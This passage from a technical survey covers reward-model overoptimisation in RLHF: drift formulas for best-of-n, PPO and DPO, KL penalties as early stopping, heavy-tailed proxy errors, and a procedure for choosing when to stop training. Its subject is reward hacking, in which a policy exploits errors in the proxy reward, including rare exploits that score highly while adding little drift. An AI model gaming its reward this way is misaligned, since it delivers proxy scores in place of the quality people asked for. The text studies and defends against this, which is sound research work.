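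The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward in reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in drift. But a quadratic in the distance d, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. These fits therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they do not show that DPO behaves more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-n.

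These methods can overoptimise because the preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A, and no pair includes a third response, C. The DPO loss is lowest whenever training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. This can be true of a policy that splits its probability equally between A and B, and also of one that almost always returns C. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

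The usual training statistics did not reveal the problem. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs reliably predicted win rate. The probability of the preferred responses often fell too, but win rates rose during the early part of that fall, so it was not a reliable warning sign. A developer using these methods therefore has to generate responses from checkpoints during the first pass through the data and judge them directly.

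All of these runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so they can't show whether step size changes the curve. The SimPO runs described earlier varied the learning rate, but the lower rate may have done better only because training stopped at an earlier point on the same curve. Online DPO doesn't rely on fixed pairs, but it brings back the proxy reward model and its errors.

| Method | Settings that control drift | How drift grows | Evidence |
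|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n | ln n − (n − 1)/n | Proven as an upper bound, and close to exact when repeated responses are rare |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning rate, updates, batch size, passes, sampling frequency, KL penalty | Roughly with the square of the number of updates when there is no penalty, plus a linear part from noise | Quadratic growth measured on language models; the noise part and the effect of the learning rate derived |
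| Supervised fine-tuning | Source of the responses, learning rate, updates | No general law; depends on how far the data is from the initial policy | Compared with reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model and a toy task |
| DPO, IPO and SLiC | β, choice of loss, learning rate, updates | Rises almost throughout training; no established formula | Measured at three model sizes but only one learning rate |

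## KL penalties, the fall in true reward, and when to stop

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning reach their highest gold reward at different amounts of drift. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method that relates gold reward to drift. A developer can fit the formula for their method to a pilot run, estimate where gold reward peaks, and plan to stop before that point.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

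Let R be the rise in gold reward since the start of optimisation, and d the distance, the square root of the drift. For best-of-n the fitted curve is

R = d(α − β_fit d),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β_fit ln d).

Each method has its own pair of coefficients. Gao and colleagues call the second coefficient β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty weight β, so the subscript distinguishes them.

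Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2β_fit d, so the peak is at d = α/(2β_fit). With α = 1 and β_fit = 0.2, that is a distance of 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β_fit − β_fit ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β_fit − 1),

and the gain there is β_fit × d. With α = 1 and β_fit = 0.4, the peak is at a distance of 4.48, or about 20 nats, and the gold reward has risen by 1.79. Small changes in β_fit move this peak a long way.

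| β_fit, with α = 1 | Distance at the peak | Drift at the peak (nats) | Gold gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 |
| 0.40 | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.50 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |

An error of an eighth in β_fit can therefore double the estimated stopping point, but the curve is fairly flat near its peak. If x is the distance divided by the peak distance, the gain is x(1 − ln x) times the peak gain, whatever the coefficients. A policy gets 85% of the peak gain at a quarter of the peak drift and 95% at half of it. The gain is 92% of its peak at twice the peak drift, 61% at four times, and zero at 7.4 times. Stopping too early loses less of the gain than overshooting by the same factor, and it also saves computation.

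In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β_fit fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute β_fit mostly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses, and think noise in its scores lowers α.

The best-of-n formula has passed a stricter test than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from low to high drift, but they had chosen its form after seeing the data. That formula cannot be right near zero drift, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but it made the extrapolations substantially worse.

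### From drift to a number of updates

When signal dominates and there is no penalty, distance grows in proportion to the cumulative step size, so d = cηT for some constant c. The peak then comes after

T = exp(α/β_fit − 1) / (cη)

updates. Doubling the learning rate halves this number and leaves the height of the peak unchanged. For example, a policy that has drifted 0.5 nats after 100 updates is at a distance of 0.71. With the coefficients above, it will reach its peak after about 634 updates, or 317 at twice the learning rate.

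Sampling noise complicates the forecast. A higher learning rate adds drift from noise, so the measured peak occurs at a higher total drift, as in the earlier worked example. If the noise also makes the responses worse, the peak will be lower too. The fits do not test either prediction.

### Why a KL penalty can act like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty weights. With higher weights, drift levelled off during training. The gold reward levelled off too, at the value an unpenalised run had at the same drift. At a given drift, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. They therefore switched the penalty off in all their other experiments.

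Exact natural-gradient steps show how a penalty can do this. Without a penalty, each update adds η to λ in the tilted policy π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(λr(y)). The penalty replaces the reward r(y) with r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π0(y)). For a tilted policy, the log-ratio is λr(y) plus a constant, so what remains of the reward is (1 − βλ)r(y). Each update therefore adds η(1 − βλ) to λ, and after T updates

λ = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^T) / β.

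The policy moves through the same family of tilted policies in the same order, slowing to a halt as λ approaches 1/β. The table assumes normally distributed proxy rewards with variance 1, η = 0.01 and β = 0.5.

| Updates | λ with the penalty | Drift with the penalty (nats) | Drift without it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 400 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 50 |

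After 200 updates, the penalised policy is identical to the policy an unpenalised run would reach after about 127. In this setting, the penalty's only advantage over stopping early is that it keeps the policy near one point even if nobody is monitoring the run.

In the formula, λ rises smoothly only if ηβ is below 1. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related update that applies the penalty to the new policy instead of the old one. If the program treats a whole response as a single choice, this update replaces (1 − ηβ)^T with (1 + ηβ)^(−T), so λ never overshoots and has the same limit.

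A penalty stops a run at a useful point only if 1/β is close to the best λ. In the earlier example with three responses, gold reward peaked near λ = 1.3, so the weight should be about 0.77. A weight of 0.25 would let the policy pass the peak and settle at λ = 4, where the gold reward was −0.74. Published weights are often far smaller. At InstructGPT's weight of 0.02, λ could rise to 50, and normally distributed rewards with variance 1 would give a drift of 1,250 nats. Real reward distributions don't stay normal that far into the tail, but a penalty this weak probably does little to end a run, so the number of updates determines where it stops.

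### Where the equivalence fails

Gao and colleagues caution that other hyperparameters might change their result. They also point out that PPO already discourages large moves away from a recent policy, so the policy drifts from π0 much more slowly. This indirect restraint appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they do not know why.

The update rule is one reason the equivalence can fail. Ordinary gradient steps on separate logits do not follow the tilted policies, but with a penalty they still end at a tilted policy, because it is the optimum of the penalised objective. In the three-response example, an unpenalised run that stops at 0.58 nats has a gold reward of 0.89. A run with β = 0.5 eventually settles at the same drift with a gold reward of only 0.44, though its proxy reward is slightly higher. This effect may also explain why penalised runs had more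 proxy reward at a given drift in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, although they used Adam and sampled gradients.

An adaptive penalty, which raises or lowers β during training to keep drift near a target, can hide this kind of deterioration. If it holds the three-response policy at 0.58 nats, the gold reward can still fall from 0.89 towards 0.44 as training continues. The policy can keep changing while the KL curve is flat, so gold checks need to continue after drift levels off.

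Sampling noise breaks the equivalence in the penalty's favour. Without a penalty, noise drift grows for as long as training lasts. A penalty pulls random movements back, and under SGD the two effects balance when noise drift reaches about

η tr(Σ) / (4βB).

In the earlier worked example, with 1,000 directions, η = 0.001 and B = 10, a policy trained with a KL penalty weight of 0.05 settles at 2 nats of signal drift and 0.5 of noise drift. An unpenalised run that stops at the same expected reward has 1.0 nat of noise drift. The penalised run needs more samples, however, because it takes about 60,000 updates to get within 5% of its final reward, while the unpenalised run reaches that reward in 20,000. Doubling the learning rate raises the penalised run's noise drift to 1.0 nat without raising its reward, so the learning rate affects where a penalised run settles on the graph of reward against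 drift.

### What a penalty guarantees

Chang and colleagues prove a limit on drift that does not contain the learning rate. After t − 1 iterations, the KL between the current and initial policies, for any partial response and the choice of its next token, is at most

r_max (t − 1) / β,

where r_max is the largest value the critic can output. The proof compares the new policy with the option of leaving the policy as it was. Changing it can raise the expected score by at most r_max, so an update that is worth making can raise the KL by at most r_max/β.

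The proof assumes that training starts at the supervised policy, that the critic's outputs lie between 0 and r_max, and that every update solves its optimisation problem exactly. PPO does not satisfy the last condition. The limit is also very loose. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.05, it rises by 20 nats at every token with each iteration, without levelling off.

For a whole response, a simpler argument gives a more practical limit. If the penalised objective, proxy reward minus β times drift, is no lower than at the start of training, then

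drift ≤ (rise in proxy reward) / β.

At a KL weight of 0.05, a policy that has gained 1 point of reward should have drifted at most 20 nats from π0. A policy that has drifted further scores below π0 on the run's objective, which suggests noisy updates, steps that are too long or a faulty KL estimate.

Neither limit gives any information about gold reward, and changes elsewhere in training can matter more than the penalty. Chang and colleagues developed a method that starts many of its generated responses from partial responses in a dataset instead of from the prompt alone. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with three seeds, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. Their method won 70.2% of comparisons at a drift of 16.8 nats, and PPO won 62.3% at 16.3 nats. Changing how responses were collected produced better summaries at almost the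 same drift, which choosing a better stopping point for PPO could not have shown.

### When rare errors are very large

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that low drift may not protect a policy if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if proxy rewards under π0 are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily little drift.

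The construction makes very rare, very high-scoring responses less rare. Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t³. Responses that score above 100 then appear once in a million tries and average 150 points. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 1.5 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that produces responses scoring above 10,000 once in ten thousand tries gains just as much, with a KL divergence of 0.002 nats. If the high scores are errors unrelated to quality, the gold reward doesn't improve, and the KL penalty is almost zero.

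The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would both keep growing. They also found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing useful to a policy. A policy that produced the best text from the search 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and gain about 0.02 points of reward.

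Overoptimisation can occur even when reward errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. They suggest that gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because errors and quality were not independent. Capping the proxy reward removes the problem caused by heavy tails but not the one caused by this dependence. A rare exploit may not show up in average drift, so developers should also log the highest proxy scores in each batch and read the responses that received them.

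### Changing the reference policy

The reference policy in the KL penalty can be a policy other than π0. With a reference ρ, the penalised optimum is ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Changing the reference therefore changes the final policy, even when the gradients are exact.

*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the same model twice with different random seeds and used the average of their weights as the reference. The averaged model already had a higher mean proxy reward than either fine-tuned model. On three benchmarks and with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, policies trained with this reference beat ordinary PPO policies in 50.7% to 57.2% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Using the second fine-tuned model alone as the reference did worse than PPO, so the improvement depended on averaging.

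The best penalty weight also changed, from 0.2 for PPO to 0.01 for the new method. PPO produced gibberish at 0.01, but the published evidence is a single response, which shows that PPO can collapse under a weak penalty but not how often. With the averaged reference, a strong penalty made responses shrink towards zero length. An empty response has no tokens on which to differ from the reference, so its KL is zero. The policy starts some distance from an averaged reference, which may be why it can reduce the penalty from the first update by writing less.

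Other methods update the reference during training, either by replacing it with the current policy from time to time or by using a moving average of the policy's parameters, as Zhang and Ba do in *EMA Policy Gradient*. The penalty then no longer halts drift from π0. In the exact-gradient example with η = 0.01 and β = 0.5, suppose the reference moves 0.5% of the way towards the policy at each update. After 1,000 updates, λ is 5.5 and the drift is 15 nats, compared with 2 nats for a fixed reference and 50 with no penalty. The KL in the penalty, measured from the moving reference, stays at about 0.5 nats.

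Replacing the reference periodically has the same effect, but in jumps. If the program updates the reference each time λ rises by 2, drift from π0 is 2 nats after one stage, 8 after two and 18 after three, but the KL divergence used in the penalty never exceeds 2 nats. Developers who use a moving reference should therefore keep a copy of π0 and measure drift from it separately.

### How much drift the preference data can support

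A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit for M comparisons and a drift budget of K nats, assuming that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It stands for how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others.

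The part with K is the usual limit on reward from a given drift. The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The highest of n normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean.

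The paper therefore recommends a budget K that rises by the same amount as ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats to it. If p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain from 3.9σ to 5.2σ.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those pairs. They optimised against each proxy with best-of-n, up to n = 8,192, and with tilting, which they approximated by reweighting samples from the initial policy. A straight line in √(ln M) fit the highest gold gain with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones.

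These results clearly show diminishing returns to data, but the square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in ln M fitted about as well (0.990 against 0.992 with clean labels), and the difference was not statistically significant. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the drift at which it occurs. The largest n corresponds to only 8 nats, so the experiments would have missed any peak beyond that.

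The experiments did not train policies with gradients, and PPO has to drift much further than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A developer can therefore use ln(pM) to judge how a budget should change when the dataset grows, but needs a pilot run to set PPO's budget in nats.

Gao and colleagues also found that proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making four passes over the same data did not improve gold reward, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. In Chang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee, the proxy's estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, but more iterations or a weaker penalty multiply that error's effect on the final policy.

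### Retraining the reward model during the run

Instead of stopping for good at the peak, a developer can collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new proxy on them and continue. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of this iterated RLHF. If k proxies in turn each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, the total gain is

R = d(α − β_fit ln d + β_fit ln k),

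which is β_fit d ln k more than with one proxy. With α = 1, β_fit = 0.4 and a total distance of 4.48, four proxies give a gain of 4.28 instead of 1.79.

That estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes that each new proxy has the same α and β_fit as the first, and that every stage moves the policy in the same direction, so that the distances add up. As k grows, each stage gets shorter and the estimate relies more on the curve near zero, where it fits worst. The formula's slope is infinite at zero, so the predicted gain grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum number of stages, which they leave to future research. They also note that new proxies do not undo the reduction in α caused by noise.

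### A stopping procedure

The procedure below combines the fitted curve with direct checks. It needs human judges or a gold model that was not used to train the proxy.

1. Run a pilot with the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and penalty planned for the final run. Save checkpoints at roughly equal steps in distance, not in updates, and continue until gold reward has visibly fallen if the budget allows it.

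2. Measure drift, proxy reward and gold reward at each checkpoint on held-out prompts. Human judges can compare each checkpoint with π0, and a win rate w converts roughly to a reward difference of ln(w/(1 − w)). With 400 independent comparisons per checkpoint, two win rates near 50% must differ by about 7 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With 1,600, 3.5 points are enough.

3. Fit the curve. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d gives R/d = α − β_fit ln d, so a plot of R/d against ln d should be a straight line with intercept α and slope −β_fit. Leave out the checkpoints with the lowest drift, where the formula fails and small errors in R become large errors in R/d.

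4. Treat an extrapolated peak with suspicion. Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 0.4, and a pilot measures gold gains at distances of 1, 2 and 3. If the last measurement is too high by 0.1, the estimated peak moves from 20 nats to 28. Pilot runs that pass the peak avoid this problem.

5. Set the drift budget at about half the estimated peak drift. By the fitted curve this gives up about 5% of the gain, which is a small price for protection against an error in the estimate. Use the growth of drift in the pilot to forecast how many updates the run will take, but stop at the measured drift and not at the forecast. If the learning rate, batch size or number of passes has to change, run a new pilot.

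6. Check gold reward during the final run, for example at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the budget and again at the end. Stop early if it falls clearly below its best value while the proxy reward is still rising. If drift levels off before reaching the budget, keep checking at regular intervals of updates.

7. Choose the checkpoint with the highest gold reward, then measure it again on new prompts with new labels. The best of several noisy measurements is usually too high, and a gold model that has helped to choose the checkpoint is no longer an independent judge of it.

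8. To go further, collect fresh comparisons of responses from the chosen checkpoint and first measure how often the old proxy agrees with them. If agreement has dropped well below its level on the original data, train a new proxy before any more updates. Then repeat the pilot from the new starting point, because the old values of α and β_fit describe a proxy that is no longer in use.
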